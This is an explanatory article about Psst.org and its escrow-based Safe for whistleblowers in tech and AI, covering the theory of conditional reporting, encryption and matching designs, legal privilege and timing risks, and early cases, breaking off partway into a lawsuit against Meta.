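# Psst.org and collective, escrow-based whistleblowing for tech and AI workers

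## Why insiders stay silent, and the idea behind Psst.org

Psst.org is a US nonprofit that gives free legal and media help to people in technology companies and government who have seen something worrying at work. It tries to bring whistleblowers forward in groups. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses information about harm or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Psst.org's main tool is the Safe, an encrypted online service where an insider can deposit a written concern on the understanding that nothing happens until someone else reports a similar one. Anyone who would rather not wait can ask for a lawyer at once.

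Jennifer Gibson, Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras founded Psst in September 2024 and opened the Safe on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer, is the founder reporters quote most, and TIME's profile that month could give the impression that Psst was her project alone. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) gives a fuller history. Scorah, who grew up as a Jehovah's Witness and later spoke out against the community's restrictions, had been president of Lioness, a group that helps whistleblowers tell their stories. Petras, a former journalist, had headed operations at the Signals Network, a whistleblower support group where Gibson ran the protection programme. Gibson was Psst's legal director until February 2026, when she became executive director (Psst, 2026).

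Psst had five employees in August 2025, plus a network of outside lawyers who work free or for a share of any award (Jones, 2025, *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*). By the summer of 2026, its *About US* page listed Gibson, Scorah, a staff attorney, an engagement manager and a law student on a summer fellowship, but no longer Petras. Seed money came from a Silicon Valley community charity and from individual donors whom the founders declined to name to CJR. Siviq's *Psstorg Incorporated*, a page of data from the group's 2024 tax return, lists revenue of $89,500, spending of $53,826, most of it fees to contractors, and no pay for the three founders.

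### Risk and missing pieces

Gibson calls the main obstacle the first-mover problem. Several insiders share a concern, but each stays silent because the first to speak bears most of the risk. "But nobody wants to be first," she told TIME. Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who gave a reporter more than 100,000 company records, now sits on Psst's board. He admits he waited many months for a colleague to step forward, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

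The fear is reasonable. According to Jones, Meta dismissed some 20 people who had leaked company information to the press, and took legal action against a former executive who had written a memoir. In October 2026, three people whom OpenAI had recently fired said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo (2026), *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Whoever is right, colleagues with similar worries have a new example of what may happen if they speak up.

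*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012), which uses sexual harassment as its main case, gives two reasons why the second person to speak is so much safer than the first. An employer can easily discredit a lone accuser but has more trouble dismissing several people as disgruntled. Many witnesses are also unsure whether what they saw was wrong, and they become more confident when someone else objects to the same thing. The second reason probably matters a lot in AI, where there is so little regulation that most concerns involve nothing clearly illegal, according to AIWI's *Psst* entry in a directory of support for AI whistleblowers.

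The founders also say that knowledge of wrongdoing is often scattered among insiders. Gibson told CJR that during the war in Gaza, three people at Meta each had one piece of information about how the company was moderating posts. Two were working with different journalists and one with a civil society group, and the story never came out. Only Gibson has given this account, and it is hard to check because the story was never published. It does fit Jones's finding that technology companies divide up information so that no single employee sees the whole of a potential harm. Ed Pierson, a Boeing whistleblower on Psst's board, believes that contact with other Boeing employees could have revealed the company's failings more fully and sooner.

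The three Meta insiders had the courage to speak, since all of them had already gone to somebody, but they needed one place where their fragments of information could be combined. Lowering the risk of speaking would not have helped them on its own. Pooling information, however, would do little for someone too frightened to contribute any. The founders want the Safe to both reduce the risk and pool the information.

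### Information escrow and Callisto

Psst is built on an older idea, the information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and releases it only on a condition that the parties fix in advance, such as the arrival of a second similar report. Ayres and Unkovic, who set out the theory, compare reluctant accusers to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe. None wants to dive for fish first because there may be a killer whale in the water, so they all go hungry. Unlike the penguins, accusers often cannot tell whether anyone else is in the same position.

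Escrow makes reporting less risky because depositors know their report will not go forward alone, even though they do not know whether they are first or second. It also makes reports more credible. Once an accusation is public, an investigator has to consider whether later ones copy it. Two people who deposit without knowing about each other's reports cannot be copying, although they could still have colluded beforehand.

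By 2012, related escrow schemes had produced mixed results. A 2004 dating escrow for graduating Yale students revealed a "crush" only if the other person had also named the depositor, and it made 856 couples from 5,143 entries. A Nebraska scheme for litigants, which disclosed settlement offers only if they were compatible, received 252 offers and settled one case. Most of the offers apparently had no counterpart from the other side. Even a well-designed escrow needs people on both sides of a possible match to use it.

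Callisto applied the idea to sexual assault on university campuses. A student can record an allegation and instruct the system to release it only if another allegation names the same person. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018), a paper on the cryptography of such systems, reported that Callisto reached 13 universities with more than 100,000 students. Gibson told GIJN that the Safe was loosely modelled on Callisto.

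The Safe keeps Callisto's conditional release and its promise that people won't come forward alone, but it matches reports differently. Callisto matches reports that name the same perpetrator, so they clearly belong together. The Safe matches reports about the same organisation and the same kind of concern. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, an account of a Harvard laboratory's work with Psst, Trapp gives the example of two employees who independently flag fraud at one company. In a firm with tens of thousands of staff, those could be two unrelated frauds. The opposite error matters as much. Two reports about parts of the same story may go unmatched because they seem to concern different subjects, such as privacy and safety.

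The evidence also differs. Two students who accuse the same man usually describe separate events, which together suggest a pattern, whereas two engineers may be describing a single decision that both heard about in the same meeting. Their agreement helps establish that the decision happened, but the second report adds nothing if both misunderstood it.

### How many people have to be willing

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether escrow leads to more disclosures than relying on people to come forward alone. A small calculation can still show which of those numbers matter, though it is only an illustration and assumes that people decide independently of one another.

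Suppose *n* people know of a problem, and each would speak out alone with probability *p*. The chance that at least one speaks out is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose instead that each makes a deposit with probability *q*, and that the threshold, the number of similar deposits needed before any is opened, is two. The chance of a match is then 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹, which subtracts the chance that nobody deposits and the chance that exactly one person does.

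| People who know | Route | Chance that each acts | Chance that someone speaks, or that a match occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Speaking alone | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | Escrow, threshold of two | 10% | 26% |
| 10 | Escrow, threshold of two | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | Escrow, threshold of three | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | Speaking alone | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | Escrow, threshold of two | 10% | 2.8% |

With ten witnesses, escrow does better only if it raises each person's willingness from 1% to above about 5%. That seems attainable, since making a sealed deposit is much easier than making a public accusation. With three witnesses, willingness must rise to just over 10%, so escrow still does slightly worse even if willingness increases tenfold.

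The comparison also makes escrow look better than it is, because after a match both depositors must still agree to go further before anything is disclosed. On the other hand, people in one company rarely decide independently. A scandal or a round of firings may push several of them to deposit in the same month, and when the average rate is low, such clustering makes matches more likely than the table suggests. They must also choose the same service. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* notes that two victims of the same person may not trust the same escrow, in which case no match is possible.

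When an escrow is available, some people who would have spoken may deposit instead, which the table does not account for. Ayres and Unkovic included this effect in a simulation of harassment on a campus. They assumed that one victim in ten would complain directly if there were no escrow. With an escrow, 5% of those complainants would use it instead, as would 15% of the victims who would otherwise have kept silent. The average chance that a harassing professor faced investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%, even though about 74% of deposits never found a match. With a threshold of three, 97% went unmatched, and the chance of investigation was 2.7% lower than with no escrow.

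Two other changes wiped out the benefit. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, escrow slightly reduced the chance of investigation, from 94.6% to 93.8%. When they kept the original assumption of one in ten, the gain disappeared once about 30% of those direct complainants used the escrow instead. The inputs were guesses collected informally from professors and students, so the exact percentages are not reliable. Still, it makes sense that escrow suits settings where most people stay silent, several people know about the problem, and few people who would otherwise speak up use the escrow instead. Technology companies probably meet the first condition. Whether they meet the last is an open question, although Psst reduces the risk by making a lawyer available from the start, and most of its early users have asked for one immediately.

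### Whether coordination spoils the evidence

Economists have raised the deeper worry that reports may be less informative when people come forward only if others do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims, where the punishment is large relative to what the abuser gains. The abuser then has reason to stop after one offence, because a second would create a second accuser, so a real victim is likely to be the only one. Yet each victim is more willing to report when others will report too. Because of this conflict, the reports become "arbitrarily uninformative". Whether someone accuses comes to depend less on what happened than on a guess about what others will do, and crime stays frequent.

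Requiring two accusations to convict makes a defendant who commits one offence less inclined to commit the other. *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024), a later version of the paper, gives a test for this effect in its appendix. The test uses the sum *q*(1,1) + *q*(0,0) − *q*(1,0) − *q*(0,1), where each *q* is the chance of conviction when both witnesses accuse, neither does, or only one does. The effect occurs when the sum is positive. If a court convicts only on two accusations, *q*(1,1) is 1 and the other terms are 0, so the sum is 1. If a single accusation is enough, the sum is −1 and the effect reverses.

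This applies less to the Safe than to a campus tribunal because of the model's assumptions. In the model, each witness sees a separate offence, and if one has seen something, another is less likely to have. Inside a company, several people tend to know about the same conduct, so one engineer's knowledge is a sign that others know too. It is also unclear whether a firm facing a modest fine for a profitable practice meets the model's condition of heavy punishment.

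The other reply is that a match brings in people who read both accounts and can ask for more, but does not itself establish guilt. Trapp relies on this when discussing outsiders who might pose as employees, arguing that lawyers and journalists would filter out spurious reports later. Human review deals well with false or careless deposits, but it can't recover what discouraged witnesses never wrote down. A threshold of two also doesn't help someone who was the only witness to something serious.

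Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, are more favourable to the idea. In their model, people underreport because they cannot be sure that others will corroborate them, and this happens only where misconduct is widespread. Confidential "holding tanks", their term for escrows, are among the policies that can encourage reporting. But Cheng and Hsiaw also find that such policies fail or backfire under some conditions, and note that managers may respond by avoiding mentoring subordinates.

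Technology companies can respond by letting fewer employees know things. Gibson thinks they learned to lock down information and watch staff more closely from Frances Haugen's leak of internal Facebook documents. If a company cuts the number of people who know about a problem from ten to three, the chance of a match in the table falls from 26% to 2.8%, even if everyone is just as willing to deposit. Each of the three may also hold too small a piece of the information for it to be worth much alone.

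## How the Safe takes in, holds and matches deposits

### Making a deposit

Visitors to the Safe first read a warning about their device. An employer may already have logged the visit if it came from a work computer, phone or network, so Psst tells such visitors to leave, clear the browser's cache and return on a personal device with no work software on it. It also recommends Tor Browser, which hides a user's network address by relaying traffic through several computers. Encryption cannot replace these precautions, because an employer's monitoring software could record a deposit as someone types it.

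The depositor then writes a detailed description of the concern. Psst does not accept large dumps of documents, according to AIWI. Depositors can add tags for the organisation, the department and the type of concern, and leave contact details, preferably a Signal account or an encrypted email address. They then choose what should happen next:

- The deposit stays sealed unless it matches another one, at which point a lawyer gets in touch.
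- The deposit goes to Psst's lawyers at once. They aim to reply within three business days.
- The deposit stays private, with a date stamp, in case the depositor wants to act later.

Anyone who asks to be contacted, either immediately or after a match, also confirms that they are seeking legal advice. This matters for attorney-client privilege, which stops courts from demanding confidential communications made to obtain such advice.

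It is unclear whether the private-save option works. In late 2025 GIJN reported that Psst had planned it but not yet launched it. Psst listed it on the Safe's login page in August 2026, so it may have been working by then. But in December Psst's *Safe*, the public page that introduces the service, mentioned only the other two options, and nobody has published a test. According to Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model*, Hush Line, the software underneath the Safe, is meant to store no timestamps, so Psst would probably have had to add them itself. Until Psst confirms that the option works, an employee who needs a dated record would be unwise to keep the only copy there.

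Psst's lawyers look for matches by hand. They compare the tags, which they can read, and leave the descriptions encrypted. When two deposits have matching tags, a lawyer decrypts both to check that they are about the same thing, then contacts each depositor separately to discuss the legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote unless both agree to go further.

Psst's descriptions of this step differ. On its home page, Psst tells depositors that after a match they "can choose to have it de-encrypted" and sent to the lawyers. According to the login page, the lawyer decrypts first, and visitors consent to this by proceeding. The login page is the safer guide because it is more detailed and contains the terms that depositors accept. If it is right, a lawyer may read a deposit that turns out to match nothing. The optional tags would also matter a great deal,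 because a depositor who leaves them blank gives the lawyers almost nothing to compare.

### Whom a depositor has to trust

Hush Line is an open-source tip line from the nonprofit Science & Design for confidential messages to journalists and lawyers. It encrypts each message in the sender's browser with the recipient's public key, which anyone can use. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the message, so a person who copies it from the server gets scrambled text.

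Privacy Guides' *Hush Line review* (2026) says a browser is attractive because almost everyone already has one. It notes that Signal and Proton Mail require an account, which a source under stress may set up in a way that reveals who they are. It adds that SecureDrop, the Freedom of the Press Foundation's system for sending files to newsrooms, is expensive and difficult for small organisations to run.

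Users have to trust the website every time they visit because its server sends the encryption program along with the page. An intruder who controlled the server could send an altered program that copied the text before encrypting it. Follow-up conversations move to Signal, which TIME reports is slightly safer because its users don't have to trust a website's server or their own browser.

Encryption in the browser also needs JavaScript, the language web pages use to run programs, and Psst tells visitors to switch it on. Science & Design's *Hush Line*, the software's code page, lists a fallback that encrypts on the server instead, so the server has to handle the readable text first. This could unexpectedly affect the most careful depositors, because Tor Browser's strictest setting turns JavaScript off.

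Science & Design assumes that the sender is on the genuine site with a device free of malware, and that the recipient and the people running the server act in good faith. Someone who broke into the server and stole the database key still could not read messages encrypted with the recipient's own key. The Open Technology Fund (2024) published a review of Hush Line's code, but it covered a first version with no user accounts or database. The current software has both, so the review offers little reassurance about the Safe.

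The lawyer who holds the private key has the most power over a deposit. Psst calls the Safe end-to-end encrypted, which means nobody between the depositor and Psst can read a deposit, but Psst itself can. Before a match, only Psst's rules keep a lawyer from opening a sealed deposit. An opponent could sue to get the key, as TIME points out, and legal privilege protects only against opponents who respect the law.

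Gibson accepts these limits but replies that the status quo is riskier, because it depends on a shrinking number of people who are willing to wreck their careers. That is a good answer for an employee whose alternative is to go public alone, but it is less convincing for one who could contact a lawyer over Signal and get similar legal protection without leaving a written account on a web server. However, that lawyer would have no way of finding a colleague with the same concern, while leaving an account in the Safe makes such a match possible despite the extra exposure.

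### Proving where someone works

Psst wants a version of the Safe in which depositors no longer have to trust a lawyer to leave their deposits sealed. For four months in 2025 it worked on this with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab. The lab built prototypes for matching deposits without anyone reading them, and for showing that a deposit comes from an insider without revealing which one.

The usual way to check where someone works is to send a link to their work email, but the employer can see that account. The lab's checks use other evidence of employment.

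| Evidence of employment | What it proves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Someone recently connected from inside the organisation's network | Small organisations often have no recognisable addresses, and visitors may use the network too |
| Work email that a site such as LinkedIn or GitHub has already verified | The person controlled a work address when the site checked it | It excludes anyone who never verified an address, and the person may since have left |
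| Signature that the employer's mail server adds to outgoing email | The person can send email from a work address | It excludes former employees, and the message passes through the employer's own server |

For the network check, Trapp describes a way to disguise the connection so that the employer sees only traffic to a familiar website. But the employee still has to connect from the employer's network, and the Safe opens with a warning against doing that. The check on a verified address hides the person's name and most of the address. It also works for people who have left, as long as they verified the address before leaving.

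For the signature check, the lab's tool writes a harmless message, such as a shopping list, which the employee sends to a personal account and then uploads for checking. Because the tool chooses the words, nobody can pass by uploading an old email from a colleague. The server that checks the message presumably sees the employee's work address, so it has to be trustworthy too.

### Sealing deposits without relying on one lawyer

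The lab's matching system, the Rendezvous Protocol, divides control of a deposit among several servers. It works as follows:

1. The depositor's device encrypts the description so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can decrypt it.
2. The device splits the encrypted text into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations.
3. The depositor adds proof of employment and tags for the company and the issue.
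4. The servers hold the fragments until enough deposits carry the same two tags. The recipient sets this threshold.
5. Each server then sends its fragments to the recipient, who needs them from a minimum number of servers, called a quorum, to rebuild the text and decrypt it.

The splitting draws on a technique called secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. The device picks a random number, say 3, and forms

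f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11),

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The servers receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5, since 13 and 16 leave remainders of 2 and 5.

Any two shares determine the line. The first two give a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from f(1) gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The share 10, for example, shows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11, and each possible secret from 0 to 10 has exactly one slope that fits. Because the device picked the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. A quorum of *k* servers requires a polynomial of degree *k* − 1 instead of a line. Real systems use far larger numbers.

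This mathematics prevents fewer servers than a quorum from rebuilding a deposit, but the servers wait for a second deposit only because they are programmed to. If the operators of a quorum released their fragments early, they could open an unmatched deposit with the recipient's cooperation. They would need the recipient because the rebuilt text would still be locked with the recipient's key. An opponent in court would therefore have to compel both Psst and several server operators, perhaps in different countries, which is considerably harder than obtaining one lawyer's key.

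The tags have less protection. In Trapp's account, the servers sort deposits by organisation and issue, so an operator might learn that someone has reported fraud at a particular company. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* describes a way to avoid this. Its servers jointly compute a scrambled version of each tag, which shows whether two tags match without revealing them. No minority of the servers can do this alone. The lab has released prototype code for its own protocol and a white paper on how a group like Psst could use it.

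The lab also explored trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory there with keys that even the server's administrators do not have. A depositor's device can check which program is running inside before sending anything, so a program could match deposits without anyone seeing them. Users would have to trust the hardware makers, some of which have a history of security flaws in these products. Trapp suggests using chips from several makers together with the Rendezvous Protocol, so that one flawed product would not expose everything.

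Psst seems to be leaning towards the sealed processors. It advertised a contract of about three months for an engineer to build the next Safe with them. That version would still use Hush Line but would have better authentication of depositors. The advert does not mention independent servers. Gibson has also described a possible version in which a closed language model would compare deposits, so that "even I don't see it unless there's a match," as she told TIME. None of these changes was available to depositors by December 2026, when Psst still described automated pattern recognition as part of "upcoming versions". The lawyers' comparison of tags is the only matching that Psst describes as running.

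### How matching can go wrong

An employer who suspects a leak could ask a loyal manager to make a false deposit with the most likely tags and wait for a match. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* treats this as a weakness of every escrow. Checking employment would not help, since the manager works there. The paper proposes tying every report to a real identity that is revealed when there is a match, so that anyone who plants a report risks exposure. The Safe lets depositors stay anonymous, so it lacks that deterrent. Its lawyers may recognise a fake when they read it, but they have to do so before they contact anyone, because a depositor who asked to hear from Psst only after a match learns from the first message that somebody else has come forward.

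The same person might also deposit twice, perhaps to add something they had forgotten. A lawyer reading both accounts would probably notice. Software might count the two deposits as a match, because the lab's proofs of employment deliberately leave out the employee's identity, and one employee could obtain several. Trapp describes no way to tell that two proofs belong to the same person.

The design in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* limits the problem by registering people under their real identities and giving each a fixed number of reports, such as ten a year. Ideally, users would register long before they had anything to report, so that registering would not arouse suspicion. The paper suggests that a company could ask all new employees to sign up, but a company seems unlikely to do this when it is the likely subject of the reports.

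The breadth of the tags affects how often matching joins unrelated reports or misses related ones. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue tag. At an AI company, that could cover anything from a skipped test to poor security around a model. Requiring the department to match too reduces false matches but misses more real ones. Suppose two people who have seen the same problem have an 80% chance of choosing the same issue tag and, independently, an 80% chance of choosing the same department. They would match 80% of the time on the issue alone, but only 64% of the time on both.

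If depositors work in different departments and each names their own, exact matching on department will never connect them, even though theirs are the fragments Psst most wants to combine. A lawyer comparing tags by hand can disregard the difference. A language model probably could too, but it would need access to the readable text inside the sealed processor, and its mistakes would be harder to predict than those of a simple tag comparison.

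Small teams are a harder problem. If four people knew about something and the employer works out that one of them disclosed it, each has a 25% chance of being the source, other things being equal. If the employer learns that two did, the chance is 50%. A match also tells each depositor that the other is probably one of three colleagues, and in a team of two it identifies the other person. Psst promises that no depositor will learn another's identity, but it can't stop people from working out the names it withholds.

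Timing can further narrow the list of possible depositors. If deposits about a company are rare and the employer learns that one arrived two days after an incident, it can guess who made it. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* proposes that the servers regularly file decoy reports to hide the real ones. Psst has not announced anything similar.

One possible remedy is to let depositors set their own thresholds, as *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* proposes. If three people file matching reports with thresholds of two, three and five, no report opens, because no group of them is large enough to meet the threshold of everyone in it. A fourth report with a threshold of three opens every report except the one with a threshold of five. The paper argues that against an employer, one or two supporters may be hardly better than none, and that a threshold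 of 50 could make more sense. Neither the Safe nor the Rendezvous Protocol offers depositors this choice. It would do little for a team of four anyway, since a threshold of four would require every member to deposit. The main protection for two team members who match is that the match doesn't commit them to anything. After talking to a lawyer, both can still decide that the information would point too clearly to them.

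## Legal support and the record so far

### What people who ask for help receive

People who ask Psst for help first get a free conversation with one of its own lawyers, and can stay anonymous at this stage. Gibson is licensed in California, and the staff attorney, Kristin Brown, is licensed in New York and Washington, DC. In *How we can help*, Psst invites people to ask whether what they have seen is wrongdoing, whether it is illegal, and how to find out more without putting themselves at risk. People outside the United States can also apply, but would need a referral for advice on their own country's law.

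Someone who needs a lawyer for a lawsuit goes to Psst's outside network. A contingency fee, where the lawyer takes a share of any award, suits an employee with a strong claim for money. An engineer worried about a dangerous but legal product depends on lawyers willing to work for free, because a successful warning produces no award to share.

Psst also helps people who want to go public. Scorah told CJR that the team develops a story until it is "a little bit farther along than just another tip in the wild" and then takes it to a reporter who specialises in the subject. Psst says most people who share information this way remain anonymous. After publication, Psst may arrange meetings with regulators or push for congressional hearings. It also refers people to mental health specialists and introduces them to others who have spoken out.

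Psst also has a small defence fund. According to Psst's entry in AIWI's guide to funding, it can pay for legal fees, investigations, living expenses during proceedings, security and mental health care, sometimes in advance. The entry rules out no type of expense, but Psst decides case by case and gives priority to AI and technology. The main limit is probably the amount available, since Psst's entire revenue in 2024 would not have supported many people through long lawsuits.

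Psst does not take cases involving classified information, which can be a crime to share even with a lawyer if the lawyer lacks clearance. It asks people not to attach documents to a first message, and the Safe does not accept bulk documents. AIWI says purely individual labour disputes are not Psst's focus, though it will try to refer those people elsewhere. This distinction is hard to apply once an employer retaliates, because a wrongful dismissal, the subject of Psst's best-known case, is also an individual labour dispute.

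### How far privilege protects a deposit

Attorney-client privilege generally covers people who approach a lawyer for advice, even if they never become clients. Psst and Whistleblower Aid, another group that represents insiders, both rely on this rule for first messages from prospective clients. The confirmation depositors give before hearing from a lawyer is useful evidence that they want legal advice, but a court could still look at what they were actually doing.

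Privilege is clearest when someone asks for legal advice immediately. If a depositor tells Psst's lawyers not to read a message unless a colleague also writes, an employer could argue that the depositor is looking for allies rather than advice. Psst could answer that the depositor wants advice if there is a match, and that its lawyers are already working on the request when they compare tags. Psst's argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it.

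Material that someone only stores has the weakest claim to legal privilege. On its login page, Psst requires no confirmation from people who save a note privately and promises that nobody else will see the text, so no lawyer has received a communication. Notes written to prepare for consulting a lawyer may still qualify, but a diary of incidents kept in case it proves useful probably doesn't. Psst's home page doesn't separate these cases, describing the Safe as a place to keep and flag concerns "all while protected under legal privilege".

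Even where privilege applies, it covers the communication and not the facts in it. An employer who cannot obtain the deposit can still question its author under oath about what happened at work. Sending a copy of an internal memo to a lawyer does not make the memo privileged. Psst tells people that nobody can compel it to disclose its advice. This is slightly overstated, because courts make exceptions, such as when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit fraud. Privilege is also less certain for media work. US courts have disagreed about whether it covers conversations with publicity advisers, and a client who repeats legal advice to a journalist can lose the protection for it.

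### When matched people want different things

Suppose two engineers have each reported that their company skipped a safety test. One still works there and wants the company to fix the problem quietly. The other has left and wants to tell a newspaper, which could lead the company to suspect the engineer who stayed. Another pair might disagree about a settlement that requires silence, or about how to divide a reward. Two depositors' tags could also match perfectly when one is the manager whom the other blames.

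American professional rules let one lawyer represent both depositors only if the lawyer reasonably believes each will get proper representation and both give informed consent, which the lawyer must record in writing. Informing either depositor properly is hard without describing the other's situation, which Psst promises to keep confidential. By then the lawyer has read both deposits, and one may contain something that would change the other depositor's decision but that the lawyer is not free to share.

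If joint clients fall out, their lawyer usually has to stop representing both. In a lawsuit between them, neither can generally claim privilege over what they told that lawyer. Their first joint meeting may also not be privileged. Mary Inman, who now chairs Psst's board, explains in the Tech Worker Handbook, an online guide for employees, that privilege applies to a meeting only if the lawyer represents everyone present in the same matter.

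Giving each person a separate lawyer would avoid much of this, and Psst's outside network could supply them. Psst does not say in its descriptions of matching whether it does so. Lawyers also cannot fully check for conflicts when a client is anonymous. Whistleblower Aid refuses to advise anyone before verifying their identity. Psst lets people start anonymously, which makes the first call less frightening, but its lawyers would need names, or something close to them, before taking on a joint case.

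Psst's own interests can also conflict with a client's. It exists to bring information to the public and promises disclosures "maximum impact", but some clients would be better off keeping quiet. Its lawyers' duty is to the client, and Psst acknowledges on its home page that a conversation after a match may lead to nothing further.

### Trade secrets and concerns about legal conduct

Consulting a lawyer will not break a confidentiality agreement, according to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers*, though employees often fear that it will. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official is also immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if the disclosure is "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity applies even if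 the suspicion turns out to be wrong, and it covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Confidential disclosures to journalists or colleagues are not covered.

The condition about suspected violations leaves a large gap in AI, where most concerns involve nothing clearly illegal. An engineer who describes a secret training method because it seems reckless, without suspecting that it breaks any law, falls outside the immunity. The engineer therefore cannot rely on this protection if the account contains trade secrets, though that does not by itself make it unlawful to ask a lawyer about a legal but dangerous practice. The word "solely" could also exclude someone who deposits information partly in the hope of a news story.

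The immunity also doesn't prevent an employer from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a trade-secret claim against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer, because it did not yet have the facts needed to establish immunity. Psst's rule against attachments reduces this risk. Depositors can reduce it further by leaving out technical details that a lawyer doesn't need in order to understand the problem.

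### What waiting for a match can cost

A sealed deposit does not pause legal deadlines or reserve a place in the queue for a reward. Four US laws show what a depositor may lose.

| Law | Rule on timing | Risk for someone who waits |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on retaliation for reporting fraud at public companies | Employees must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it | The claim expires |
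| Occupational Safety and Health Act, on retaliation over workplace safety | Employees must complain within 30 days | The claim expires |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reward programme, which pays 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million | Information must be new to the SEC or add materially to what it knows | A colleague who reports first may earn the reward |
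| False Claims Act, on fraud against the government | The first private lawsuit blocks others based on the same facts while it is pending | A colleague's lawsuit shuts the depositor out |

The time limit for a retaliation claim starts running when the retaliation happens, so a depositor whose employer has done nothing is not at risk of missing it. But if the employer later demotes or fires that person, no lawyer will know to act, because the deposit is still sealed. The depositor has to contact Psst again or find another lawyer.

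A depositor who faces retaliation may also have no legal claim, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress, not a sealed note to a nonprofit. Employees must also show that the employer knew or suspected they had reported something. Secrecy therefore makes retaliation less likely but weakens the depositor's case if it happens anyway.

Matched depositors can report to the SEC jointly and share a reward, so a match does not have to cost them anything. However, a colleague who has never heard of the Safe may report to the agency before they do. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a separate tip page, warns that going to journalists first sometimes forfeits US whistleblower protections.

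Someone who suspects securities fraud, or whose employer has already retaliated, should therefore ask for a lawyer immediately. Waiting is less risky for an employee concerned about conduct that is legal, who usually has no reward to lose and may have no statutory claim to preserve. The trade-secret immunity also doesn't cover this employee.

### How many people have used the service

Gibson told GIJN in late 2025 that Psst had received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a test version of the Safe. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. The matching system had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled an anonymous colleague's, but Gibson could not give details, so it is unclear whether the match led to a disclosure.

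A single match is less discouraging than it looks, because the expected number of matches depends on the number of pairs of deposits. Fifty-five deposits make 1,485 possible pairs (55 × 54 ÷ 2), and doubling the deposits to 110 would make 5,995, about four times as many. With the same mix of employers and concerns, one expected match would become about four. The figure of 1,485 is a maximum, because it treats all 55 deposits as available for matching. If only 20 people had chosen to wait, there would have been 190 pairs.

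More deposits would help most if they came from workers at a few large employers, because a hundred deposits from a hundred different organisations would not match one another. Psst accepts concerns from across technology and government, which brings in more people but spreads them across more organisations.

Gibson hoped for "a couple of hundred" requests by the end of the second year and more use of matching, and acknowledged that Psst needed to make the feature better known. Neither Psst's February 2026 announcement of her promotion nor the web pages describing the service include new figures. The first-year numbers are evidence of demand for free, confidential legal advice, but they are much less informative about demand for escrow, which most users did not choose when a lawyer was available immediately.

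### Microsoft and The Knot

Psst's first case concerned Microsoft's contracts to supply AI to oil companies, which *The Atlantic* exposed. Sources differ on how many insiders were involved. GIJN mentions one whistleblower, and Psst's blog names one former employee, Holly Alpine. TIME describes a group of former employees who disclosed that Microsoft was pitching AI to oil companies while promoting the technology as a way to cut carbon emissions. Alpine may have been the public face of that group, which would explain the difference. Gibson told TIME that acting as a group had made it harder for the company to identify and punish any one source.

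The case supports the idea that insiders are safer together, but it is not evidence that the Safe works. TIME was already describing the disclosure the week the Safe opened, so the insiders must have found one another, or found Psst, some other way.

Three former employees of The Knot, a wedding-planning company, also came forward together. *The New Yorker* published their allegations of fraud and financial misconduct. According to AIWI's summary, they exposed a culture of fear and practices that cheated advertisers. Neither Psst nor AIWI attributes the case to a match. Psst might keep quiet about a match to protect its clients, but it also has good reason to publicise one because so few people use the feature. More likely, the three already knew one another or came to Psst through its founders' contacts. AIWI lists the story among the past cases "of the team", so it is unclear how much of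 the work predates the organisation.

According to its blog, Psst also helped John Williams, who told ProPublica about the inner workings of two American militias. Williams appears to have acted alone, and the case did not involve a technology employer.

### Attaullah Baig's suit against Meta

Baig worked at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, from 2021 until April 2025. He says in his complaint that a security exercise found about 1,500 engineers with unrestricted access to user data, which they could copy without leaving a trace. According to CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation*, he also says that WhatsApp had only ten engineers working on security, compared with around 200 at companies of similar size, and that attackers took over about 100,000 accounts a day.

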